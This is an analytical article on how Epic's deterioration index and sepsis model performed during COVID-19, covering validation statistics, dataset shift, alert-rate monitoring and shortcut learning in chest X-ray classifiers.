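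Singh and colleagues write that clinicians were blinded to the scores. But Ross reported on April 24, almost four weeks before the study's last admissions, that Michigan clinicians were already using the new thresholds on ward rounds and in a command centre. Doctors decide whether to move a patient to intensive care, so if a high score made them more likely to do so, the index would have looked more accurate than it was.

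The preprint also found that, in the Michigan data, the change in a patient's score had an AUROC of only 0.68 over four hours and 0.67 over eight, lower than that of the score itself. The doctor in Epic's press release had praised the index for showing "if things are changing rapidly". The model uses only the latest value of each measurement, so one odd pulse reading can raise the score and the next can lower it. Singh told Ross that a patient at high risk now "might be low risk in 15 minutes".

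### What 61 bad outcomes can settle

At the preprint's high-risk threshold, the index flagged about 30 patients, of whom 24 got worse. Another 37 patients got worse without reaching the threshold, so the sensitivity was 39% (24 of 61), with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 52%. Although that interval is wide, even at its upper end the index would have missed almost half of the patients who deteriorated, so a ward could not use it as a safety net. Michigan knew this within weeks. The published study narrowed the interval to between 30% and 48%, which supports the same conclusion.

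To plan staffing, a hospital might want to know the index's sensitivity to within five percentage points. That would take about 370 bad outcomes, or about 1,400 hospitalisations at Michigan's published rate. Michigan had 392 hospitalisations in ten weeks, at what was then the height of its epidemic.

The preprint had the least data on low-risk patients. Only 14 patients had scores that stayed at or below 37.9 for their first 48 hours, and 13 of them remained well. The true share of such patients who remain well could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 99%, so relying on this cutoff could be reckless or very safe. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 5% of such patients would get worse, a hospital would need to see about 60 of them in a row, none of whom got worse.

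Excluding the 78 patients still in hospital was a bigger weakness than it might seem, because they made up almost a third of the 252 people who otherwise qualified. The rate of bad outcomes was 35% without them, but would have been 24% if none of them had got worse and 55% if all of them had. Excluding them also over-represents patients who recovered or deteriorated quickly. In the published version, which excluded only 27 patients still in hospital, the typical bad outcome came 2.5 days after admission instead of 1.3, and the share of patients who died rose from 4% to 8.9%. Later patients may have differed in other ways too, but one would expect these changes once the slower cases were counted. A hospital in a hurry could avoid the problem by, for example, counting only what happens in the first five days after admission and including only patients who arrived at least five days before it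 extracted the data.

### A wrong count in the abstract

The published abstract has a mistake that matters to anyone planning a field hospital. It gives the low-risk group as "14 (13%)" of 286 patients, but 14 is only 5% of 286. The full paper repeats the figure in its results and also reports that the team excluded 65 patients from this analysis, but 392 minus 286 is 106. Both the 13% and the 65 fit the earlier preprint, where excluding 65 of 174 patients leaves 109, and 14 is 13% of 109. The team seems to have carried these numbers over when it updated everything else. The mismatch was already in the abstract of a revised preprint, *Validating a Widely Implemented Deterioration Index Model Among Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, and nobody corrected it before journal publication.

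The right number can be worked out from the other results. Of the 286 patients, 55 later got worse, and the low threshold had a sensitivity of 91%, so about five of the 55 were in the low-risk group. Since 90% of that group stayed well, those five made up a tenth of it, which means the group had about 50 patients, or 17% of the total. The correction makes the score more useful than the abstract suggests, because it could have freed more than three times as many beds. But about five of the patients sent to the indoor running track would have become seriously ill there. With only 50 patients in the group, the true rate of deterioration could be from 4% to 21%.

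Singh told Reuter that the team did not think 90% was enough to base a decision on, though the hospital would have considered using the threshold if the number of patients had far exceeded its capacity. That never happened, and the plan went unused.

### Working with a model nobody outside Epic can inspect

Michigan measured accuracy from stored scores and outcomes, without Epic's coefficients, and any hospital with the same record system can do likewise. The secrecy becomes a problem when the results are odd. Singh and colleagues found higher scores in patients with chronic lung disease, who were not significantly more likely to get worse. Patients with metastatic cancer were more likely to get worse, but their scores were no higher. A hospital that could see the formula might work out why and adjust it for the new disease, but a hospital that can't see it can only move the threshold.

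Vishal Khetpal and Nishant Shah, two doctors at Brown University, wrote about the score in Undark's *Amid a Pandemic, a Health Care Algorithm Shows Promise and Peril* (2021). It appeared prominently on the chart of every patient admitted to the hospitals where they worked. Epic gave doctors a list of the variables and a rough idea of how much each one counted, but not the calculations or the data behind them. Khetpal and Shah worried that the model might contain race-adjusted formulas, like those doctors have traditionally used for kidney and lung function, and asked Epic to release its equations and anonymised validation data for peer review.

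The Michigan study only partly eases that worry. Scores did not differ by race or sex, and accuracy was similar across the groups, but the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out bias against Black patients. Ruling it out by comparing groups takes far more patients than one hospital sees in a wave, but anyone with the equation could check it for a race adjustment in an afternoon.

### Was it right to use it anyway?

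There was a good case for using the index, since it was available immediately at no new cost. At the published threshold it flagged about 54 of the 392 hospitalisations, and the patient got worse in 40 of them. A response team would therefore have found one deteriorating patient for every 1.4 it visited. That is a very good use of a scarce team's time, and an unnecessary visit has little downside. For half of the flagged patients who got worse, the flag came at least 24 hours beforehand, which is enough time to find an intensive care bed.

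However, 63 of the 103 patients who got worse never reached the threshold, and a quarter of those who did reached it less than an hour and a half before they deteriorated. As at Bolton, a low score could also falsely reassure clinicians, so it was sensible to use a high score as a reason to give a patient more attention, but never to give a patient less attention because of a low score alone.

Hospitals also interpreted the scores differently. Ross reported that Parkview Health, which runs nine hospitals in Indiana and Ohio, looked at nearly 100 cases and found that 75% of patients with a score between 38 and 55 eventually went to intensive care. Parkview used that range to decide whom to watch closely and whom to transfer. At Michigan, only about one in five of the patients who never reached 68.8 got worse. Parkview may have had sicker patients or moved them to intensive care sooner, or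 its sample may have been too small to be reliable. A hospital that adopted either threshold without checking it locally would not have known whether it suited its own patients.

Being better than nothing was also too low a standard, because hospitals had other scores. Nurses can calculate the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) by hand from vital signs they already record. Michigan's first evaluation did not compare the index with a simple score like NEWS, although adding one to a test on stored records takes little extra work.

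### Later comparisons

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores, including the Epic index and NEWS, on 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.829 and the Epic index 0.808. The gap is small, but at matched thresholds the Epic index also had the lowest share of correct flags of all six scores. A machine-learning score called eCART had the highest AUROC, at 0.895. Edelson and Churpek had published on eCART before, so the result for NEWS, which anyone can use, is more informative.

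In the same study, the index's median warning time at its high-risk threshold was one hour, compared with 24 hours in the Michigan study. Much of the difference arises because Edelson and colleagues entered zero hours for every patient whom a score missed, whereas the Michigan researchers counted only patients who crossed the threshold. Under Edelson and colleagues' method, the Michigan median would have been zero, because the index missed most of the patients there who got worse. Buyers should ask which patients an advertised warning time leaves out.

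Cummings and colleagues compared the index with their own model, PICTURE, in COVID-19 patients in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. On 607 hospital stays, PICTURE scored 0.849 and the index 0.803. About 21% of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4% of other ward patients. At the 4% rate, with Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, only about a quarter of flags at a threshold of 68.8 would be right, instead of three quarters.

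Other results were worse. *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* compared the index with M-CURES, the University of Michigan's own model, and the index had an AUROC of 0.63 in the study's 500 COVID-19 patients. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, studied 13,737 patients and more than five million scores. Accuracy was acceptable when they judged each score separately but poor when they judged each hospital stay as a whole, which is closer to what ward staff care about.

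*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies and found 0.79, almost exactly the 0.80 in Epic's own documentation. Epic's figure therefore held up, unlike its figure for the Epic Sepsis Model. But the individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, and the review concludes that hospitals need to validate these tools locally. It also rates Michigan's study as at high risk of bias because it included only COVID-19 patients. That is a fair objection to applying the results to patients in general, but COVID-19 patients were the ones Michigan needed to know about. The review's table gives the study's specificity as 80%, while the study's own figures imply about 95%. A hospital planning its response team would expect 58 false alarms at the first figure and 14 at the second.

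Measures of accuracy do not show whether patients do any better. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, published in 2024, provides some evidence on that question from 9,938 Stanford patients in 2021 and 2022. It used a regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it, assuming the two groups are otherwise similar. With the alert and Stanford's accompanying response, the risk of a rapid response call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower. The result applies most directly to patients near the threshold.

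The largest claim so far comes from RWJBarnabas Health, which sends the index's alerts to rapid response teams at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, which describes a study published in 2026, reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system was introduced. This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed over the same period could have contributed, and the researchers credit staff training and awareness as well as the alerts. RWJBarnabas also took its time validating the index. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a committee began this work at the main hospital in February 2023, adjusted the index after finding it too sensitive, and set the top alert at 60. The researchers now want to try alerts for patients whose scores are rising fast,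 although that signal did worse than the plain score in Michigan's first 174 patients.

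## The Epic Sepsis Model: alerts that surged when the patients changed

Michigan Medicine decided to use Epic's deterioration index for COVID-19, but it made no such decision about the Epic Sepsis Model, which was already sending alerts to staff when the pandemic began. The sepsis model kept scoring every inpatient as the wards filled with people who had a disease absent from its training data. In April 2020 the hospital paused the alerts because nurses could not keep up with them.

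### What the model predicts and what an alert asks for

Epic released the model in 2018. Like the deterioration index, it adds up weighted inputs from the patient record. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Karandeep Singh described its score, which runs from 0 to 100, as the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

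Michigan set its threshold at 6, so a nominal risk of 6% was enough to trigger an alert. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that this was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A low threshold makes sense for a condition that kills quickly, but it means many alerts will be false even when the model works as designed.

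An alert prompts staff to examine the patient and consider starting treatment. That usually means blood cultures, a test for lactate (which rises when tissues are short of oxygen), antibiotics and intravenous fluids. On a COVID-19 ward, a nurse also had to put on protective equipment before seeing the patient.

COVID-19 and bacterial sepsis look alike in the data because both can cause fever, a fast pulse, rapid breathing and low oxygen. Severe COVID-19 can also meet the modern definition of sepsis, which covers organ failure from any infection, including viral ones. A correct sepsis alert could therefore still prompt the wrong treatment, since antibiotics don't work against viruses. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors gave them to many COVID-19 patients in case they also had a bacterial infection, which could have raised those patients' scores further.

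### Fever stopped meaning what it had meant

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues used the Michigan case to explain dataset shift, in which the data a model receives in use no longer match its training data. They wrote that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis at Michigan. When Epic built the model, a fever in a hospital patient was a fairly good clue to a bacterial infection. In April 2020 it was often a sign of COVID-19, but the model still gave it the same weight.

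The letter sorts the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. A pandemic can bring all three at once. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites research showing that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a prediction than the result did. A hospital that starts ordering the same set of blood tests for every suspected COVID-19 patient could raise their risk scores without anyone becoming more ill.

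Singh co-wrote the letter with, among others, Suchi Saria, who gave her affiliation as Bayesian Health, which sells a competing sepsis tool. Neither fact makes the explanation wrong, but the letter contains no measurements to support calling the Michigan alerts "spurious".

### Counting the alerts at 24 hospitals

Four months later, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) reported measurements in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, using scores from four health systems: the University of Michigan, NYU Langone, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. They aligned the hospitals by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The last column below shows how many alerts the hospitals would have had if the rate from three weeks before the first case had continued.

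| Week beginning, in days from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert | Alerts at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% | 953 |
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% | 956 |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 922 |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 806 |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 644 |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 622 |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% | 607 |
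| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% | 613 |

From the week beginning three weeks before the first case to the week beginning three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, mainly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, while alerts rose by 43%. At the old rate, 6,634 patients would have produced about 622 alerts a day, less than half the actual number. The rise was clearest at the larger hospitals, while the smaller ones varied more. Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows* reports that Epic declined to comment.

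### When a limit on the alert rate would have given warning

A hospital can calculate its alert rate the same day, without waiting to learn which patients had sepsis. The table can therefore show roughly when a simple limit on that rate would have detected the change.

In the eight weeks before the first case, the rate stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% and averaged 9.0%. A common rule in quality control sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, here 10.3%. The rate was 10.6% in the week beginning on day 7, so a manager checking at the end of that week, on day 13, would have seen that it was over the limit. The following week it reached 15.2%, above a cruder limit of one and a half times the average (13.5%), so a manager using that limit would have known by day 20. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, or roughly between day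 21 and day 28. The tighter limit would have given the manager at least a week's notice before the pause, and the cruder one between a day and a week.

Counting alerts without dividing by the number of patients would have worked less well. In the week beginning on day 7, alerts were slightly below their usual number because the hospitals were emptying. A limit set the same way on the daily count would have been about 1,047, just above the next week's figure of 1,042. The count would not have given a warning until day 27. It is still worth tracking because it shows how much work the nurses have.

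This illustration uses pooled data and limits chosen after the event. A single hospital's rate varies more. With 400 inpatients and a usual rate of 9%, chance alone would typically move the weekly figure by about half a percentage point, and by more in practice because the same patients tend to trigger alerts day after day. A hospital of that size might have missed the rise to 10.6%, or had false warnings from such a tight limit, but it would have been very unlikely to miss a rise to 15%.

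### Did the model fail?

Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure accuracy, so their counts don't show how well the model performed. After hospitals cancelled planned surgery, the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a good sepsis model should flag a larger share of sicker patients.

Emptier wards explain only part of the rise in the alert rate. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 patients missing from the later count would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced only the earlier 953 alerts a day, a rate of 14%. The actual figure was 1,363, so at least 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were more ill than before, or whose data looked more like those of sepsis patients. Many of them were very ill, as Michigan's study of the deterioration index had found.

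Some of the extra alerts were therefore probably correct, but even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward. Wong, Cao, Singh and colleagues wrote only that dataset shift "could have" caused the increase, which fits the evidence better than the letter's word "spurious". The model behaved differently when the patients changed, but nobody has shown how much less accurate it became.

The model already performed poorly at Michigan before the pandemic. A separate external validation, published in June 2021, covered 38,455 hospitalisations there between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which only 843 were sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

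The model's AUROC was 0.63. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, so Tech Brew (2021) misread the figure when it reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time". A nurse who answered the alerts would have found sepsis about one time in eight. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Patel and colleagues found 0.65 when they pooled three studies covering 11 sites. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

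Another problem was that much of the model's apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020 and found an AUROC of 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only scores from before staff had ordered any tests or treatment for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria.

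Some evidence supports the model. At MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, researchers ran a randomised project in the emergency department that sent the alerts to pharmacists as well as clinicians. Patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, without more harmful treatment, according to Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*. Emergency patients range from the barely ill to the dying, which makes them easier to rank than a ward full of sick people. In a comparison of nine hospitals described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. COVID-19 moved many hospitals towards that mix of patients within a month.

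### What Epic changed

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it began work on a new version in February 2021, ten months after Michigan's pause and four months before the critical validation appeared. The article reports that the company also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. The new version replaces the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees, and a hospital can train it on data from its own past patients.

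The new version of the model ranks patients better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at Michigan, MetroHealth, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and Oregon Health & Science University (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham for more than five months before deciding whether to use it (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the new version without local training at Tufts Medicine, near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

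| Evaluation of version 2 | Trained locally | AUROC per hospital encounter | Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

In the four-system study, the original version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A 2025 test in MetroHealth's emergency department, which Dutta and colleagues cite, found AUROCs of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the original. But most alerts are still false, and hospitals can't safely use one another's thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 and Emory 37.

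The new version also depends on quick laboratory results. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour but had no blood count available. A surge that slowed the laboratory would probably increase that share.

The model may still depend partly on doctors' actions. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, although they conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly when they used only scores from before clinicians had recognised sepsis.

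An obvious remedy for a surge is muting, which stops further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, and they recommend it. Tuttle and colleagues are more worried, arguing that muting after an early false alarm can block a later warning that matters. When they judged each score separately, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, and muting lowered the AUROC to 0.53. The risk is real, but their measure may exaggerate it, since a nurse who has just examined a patient because of an alert will often watch that patient more closely anyway.

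None of these evaluations tested the model on a new disease. Dutta and colleagues checked accuracy week by week and found no drift, but their data came from the spring and summer of 2024, when nothing comparable to COVID-19 was happening. Local training fits the model to one hospital's patients, which helps with differences between hospitals but not with an infection the hospital has never seen. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 encounters from five months of records, far more than any hospital would have in the first weeks of an epidemic.

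By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original. The FDA has cleared a competing product from Bayesian Health, which CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes as the first of its kind to be cleared.

### What a hospital needs before it can pause a tool

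Nurses at Michigan noticed the problem before any monitoring system detected it. They reported a level of alerts that felt "untenable", in Singh's word, and the committee he chaired had the authority to stop the alerts. Both the reports and the authority were necessary. Without such a committee, the nurses would probably have started ignoring the alerts, including the correct ones, and managers would have gone on believing that the sepsis programme was running.

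Complaints are a good signal because nurses notice things that an alert rate can't show, such as alerts for patients who are already on treatment. But complaints are slow, and they depend on tired people finding time to make them. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for staff to report concerns and acknowledging each report. Tracking the weekly alert rate could help confirm what nurses report. The hospital would need a baseline from ordinary weeks for comparison, ideally including a winter, because influenza also causes fevers. Collecting this baseline takes very little work if the scores are already in the record system.

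A named person has to receive both the complaints and the weekly figure, with a deputy for when that person is ill or back on the wards. If the figure crosses the limit, that person should investigate the alerts but need not switch them off. As a quick check, a doctor could review 50 recent alerts and count how many patients had suspected bacterial sepsis. The answer will be rough. If six of the 50 did, the true share could be from 6% to 24%, so the check could reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a modest one. It would also show whether most of the alerts were for COVID-19 patients, in which case the hospital could turn them off on COVID-19 wards alone.

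The off switch should stop the alerts but leave the scoring running, so that the hospital can keep comparing scores with outcomes and decide when to resume the alerts. Michigan seems to have done this, since Kamran and colleagues had scores for its patients up to December 2020. The letter says Michigan decommissioned the model, but "paused" is more accurate, because the original version was sending alerts there again before the new one replaced it in November 2024.

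Before pausing the model, the committee also has to ask what patients will lose. The 2018–19 validation gives a rough estimate for Michigan. Over about 46 weeks, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about four a week. To find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 150 hospitalisations a week. A hospital might accept that workload in ordinary times. In April 2020, with far more alerts and a nurse in protective equipment answering each one, pausing was reasonable, provided that somebody was looking for such patients in another way.

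Replacing the alerts is harder than going back to the old checklist, because the traditional screening rules for sepsis use temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white cell count, and COVID-19 patients will meet many of those criteria too. A better substitute might be a senior nurse or doctor who goes round the wards each shift and asks whether any patient who is getting worse could have a bacterial infection. The hospital should choose that person before it needs them. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, Wong, Currey and colleagues could not run both versions of the model silently side by side because staff depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that depends on the alerts in this way may be unable to turn them off safely.

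## COVID-19 X-ray classifiers that learned the wrong signals

Many of the models researchers built in 2020 to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays were faulty from the start, whereas the Epic Sepsis Model ran into trouble because its patients changed after Epic built it (dataset shift). The X-ray models scored almost perfectly in their developers' own tests, partly because they had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from, which is called shortcut learning. Most were research models, not approved products, and few if any guided a patient's treatment. But a company that retrains a commercial X-ray reader in a hurry can introduce the same fault.

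### How a model learns the hospital instead of the disease

In the spring of 2020, teams training COVID-19 classifiers could find plenty of ordinary chest X-rays but very few from people with COVID-19. They often downloaded a few hundred COVID-19 images that others had collected from journal articles and websites, and took X-rays of uninfected patients from a large older archive. All the X-rays of infected patients then came from one source and all those of uninfected patients from another.

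During training, software adjusts the model to reduce its errors in classifying the images. Nothing in this procedure directs the model to the lungs. Any feature that separates the two groups of images can reduce the errors, and some irrelevant features separate them more reliably than a faint haze in the lung does. For instance, radiographers put a letter on each X-ray to show the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differs between hospitals. Images from journals may also have arrows drawn on them.

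The developers then test the model on images they held back from training. These images come from the same two sources, so the shortcut still works and the model scores very well. At a new hospital, infected and uninfected patients have the same style of letter on their X-rays, so the model can no longer rely on the letter to tell them apart.

Joseph Janizek, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, called this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the university's computer science school (Allen School, 2021). He explained that researchers have methods for weakening a misleading association, but these don't work when the association is perfect. If every infected patient comes from one source, the model has no examples from which it could learn to tell the source from the disease.

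### The University of Washington experiment

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested how much this mattered. Researchers had mostly released instructions for building their models instead of the models themselves, as Alex DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. So the team built a typical model from such instructions, along with many variants.

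In the study, each model was trained on one of two datasets and tested on both. The first was built to resemble the data used for most published models. The second was meant to be fairer because all its patients came from the Valencia region of Spain.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients | 408 X-rays from journal figures and websites | 1,596 X-rays from several hospitals in the Valencia region |
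| Uninfected patients | 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital | 96,270 X-rays from one hospital in Valencia |
| AUROC on held-back images from the same dataset | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| AUROC on the other dataset | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The team wrote that the models trained on the first dataset lost half their performance. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the fall from 0.992 to 0.76 removed about half of the models' advantage over guessing. The Allen School's article described this as accuracy "reduced by half", which would make the models sound little better than guessing.

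The result for the second dataset was more surprising, because drawing patients from a single region had not removed the problem. The infected patients still came from more hospitals than the uninfected ones, and from a different period.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that simpler models did no better on the other dataset, so the size of the network did not explain the gap in performance. The gap also remained when the team counted patients as infected only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the models might have been looking for visible pneumonia, which some people with a positive laboratory test do not have.

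To find out what the models relied on, the team first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the side markers, arrows, image corners or diaphragm. The map for one infected patient's X-ray highlighted only the diaphragm.

Next the team trained a second kind of network to alter X-rays of uninfected patients until they resembled those of infected patients, and the reverse. It added haze to both lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, but also changed the side markers and the image edges. The original models reliably misclassified the altered images.

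In the last and most direct test, the team swapped the side markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell to about 1/280 of their former value for the infected one. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect when swapped. In another patient's X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 collection, raised the odds about 700-fold. These are single examples, so they show that a marker can determine the model's answer but not how often it does.

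External validation can miss some of these shortcuts. Very ill patients often have X-rays taken from front to back because they cannot stand for the usual back-to-front image. A model can recognise the view in any hospital, and if infected patients are more often bedridden there too, the shortcut will still work. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, and that even the AUROC of 0.76 probably overstated how well the models could detect the disease.

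### What the reviews found

The kind of data the Washington team imitated was common. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for studies of machine learning on COVID-19 chest images released between January and early October 2020. They found 2,212 studies. Of these, 415 passed a first screening, and 61 also passed a check on whether they described their methods properly (62 in the final version, published in a journal in 2021). They judged none of the models in these studies fit for clinical use.

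Most of the papers failed the check on methods, often because they left out basic information. Of 215 rejected papers on deep learning, 132 did not adequately explain how the researchers had chosen their final model. A badly described model may still be good, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that they had excluded several high-quality papers from leading journals. Strictly speaking, their verdict therefore applies only to the 61 or 62 models they examined in detail.

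Sixteen of those 61 papers used a comparison set of pneumonia X-rays taken only from children aged one to five, and the papers commonly failed to mention this. A model can do very well at telling adults with COVID-19 from small children with pneumonia just by recognising which patients are children.

Of the 61 papers, 47 tested the model only on data from the source used in training. Thirteen reported an external test, but in one of these the test collection already contained the training images. The researchers had not realised this, because people were combining public collections and republishing them under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues called "Frankenstein datasets".

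They also cited an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.9997, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

Models that predict the course of the illness, mostly from patient records, were little better. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues updated their 2020 review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, until 2022. The last update covers 412 studies with 731 new models or validations of existing ones. Of these, 125 were for diagnosis, including 75 based on images. The team stopped appraising the diagnostic group once laboratory tests were widely available, so the final ratings cover only the other 606.

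It rated 545 of the 606, or 90%, as at high risk of bias, 32 as unclear and 29 as low. The most common problem was too few patients, which affected 408 of them. Even among the studies at low risk of bias, models did worse in external validations. Their C index, which equals the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome, was between 0.77 and 0.93 in the studies that developed them and between 0.56 and 0.78 in external validations.

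An early version of the review by Wynants and colleagues lists an external validation that a buyer should not trust. An imaging model scored 0.996 on infected patients from China and uninfected patients from the United States. A model that had learned only to distinguish Chinese from American images could have scored nearly as well.

### Training on images from NHS hospitals

Better data helped, but not enough. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, retrained ten published models on the NHS's national COVID-19 chest imaging database, which has X-rays from 26 hospitals. They excluded images from Leeds from training to test the models on patients there. The training set had 20,515 examinations, 8,337 of them from infected patients.

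Many of the original papers reported AUROCs above 0.90, but at Leeds the retrained models scored between 0.65 and 0.78. The study's evidence that the best ones were comparable to radiologists is weak. It gives the radiologists' AUROC, taken from a single earlier study, as 0.71 in one place and 0.78 in another, and those radiologists read X-rays of different patients.

The models performed worst on the patients whom hospitals find hardest to diagnose. When Harkness and colleagues excluded patients with other kinds of pneumonia, the AUROC of the best model, Xception Net, rose from 0.78 to 0.88. Its AUROC was 0.79 for people who had never smoked and 0.51, about the same as guessing, for current smokers.

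These data contained possible shortcuts too. In the training set, 83% of images from infected patients were front-to-back views, compared with 65% of images from uninfected patients. A rule that classified images by view alone, calling every front-to-back image COVID-19, would have had an AUROC of 0.59 on those images, not far below the weakest model at Leeds. The team had also labelled every X-ray from before 2019 as uninfected, so any sign of an image's age was another clue to its label.

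Cropping the images to the lungs, a common remedy, did not improve the results. It removes written marks but not the heart-monitor wires and breathing tubes in the chest area.

The only foreign test was on 852 X-rays from a hospital in Granada, Spain, where the models did worse. Xception Net missed 33% of the infected patients whose X-rays radiologists had rated as severe, 70% of the moderate cases and 94% of the mild ones. Overall, it found only about a quarter of the infected patients. Shortcuts may explain part of this, but the two countries' data also defined COVID-19 differently. An NHS X-ray counted as a COVID-19 case if the patient tested positive between 14 days before it and 28 days after, while in Granada the positive test had to be within 24 hours of the X-ray. The team also kept the threshold at 0.5 everywhere, and with a lower one the models would have caught more cases in Granada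 but raised more false alarms.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since found shortcuts in many other kinds of medical image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists examples including the manufacturer of an MRI scanner and the ink that surgeons use to mark skin. In earlier work, the same team found that models for detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans were using signs of the patient's sex and race that nobody could see in the images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds hospital workflows as a cause, and these can change within days in a pandemic.

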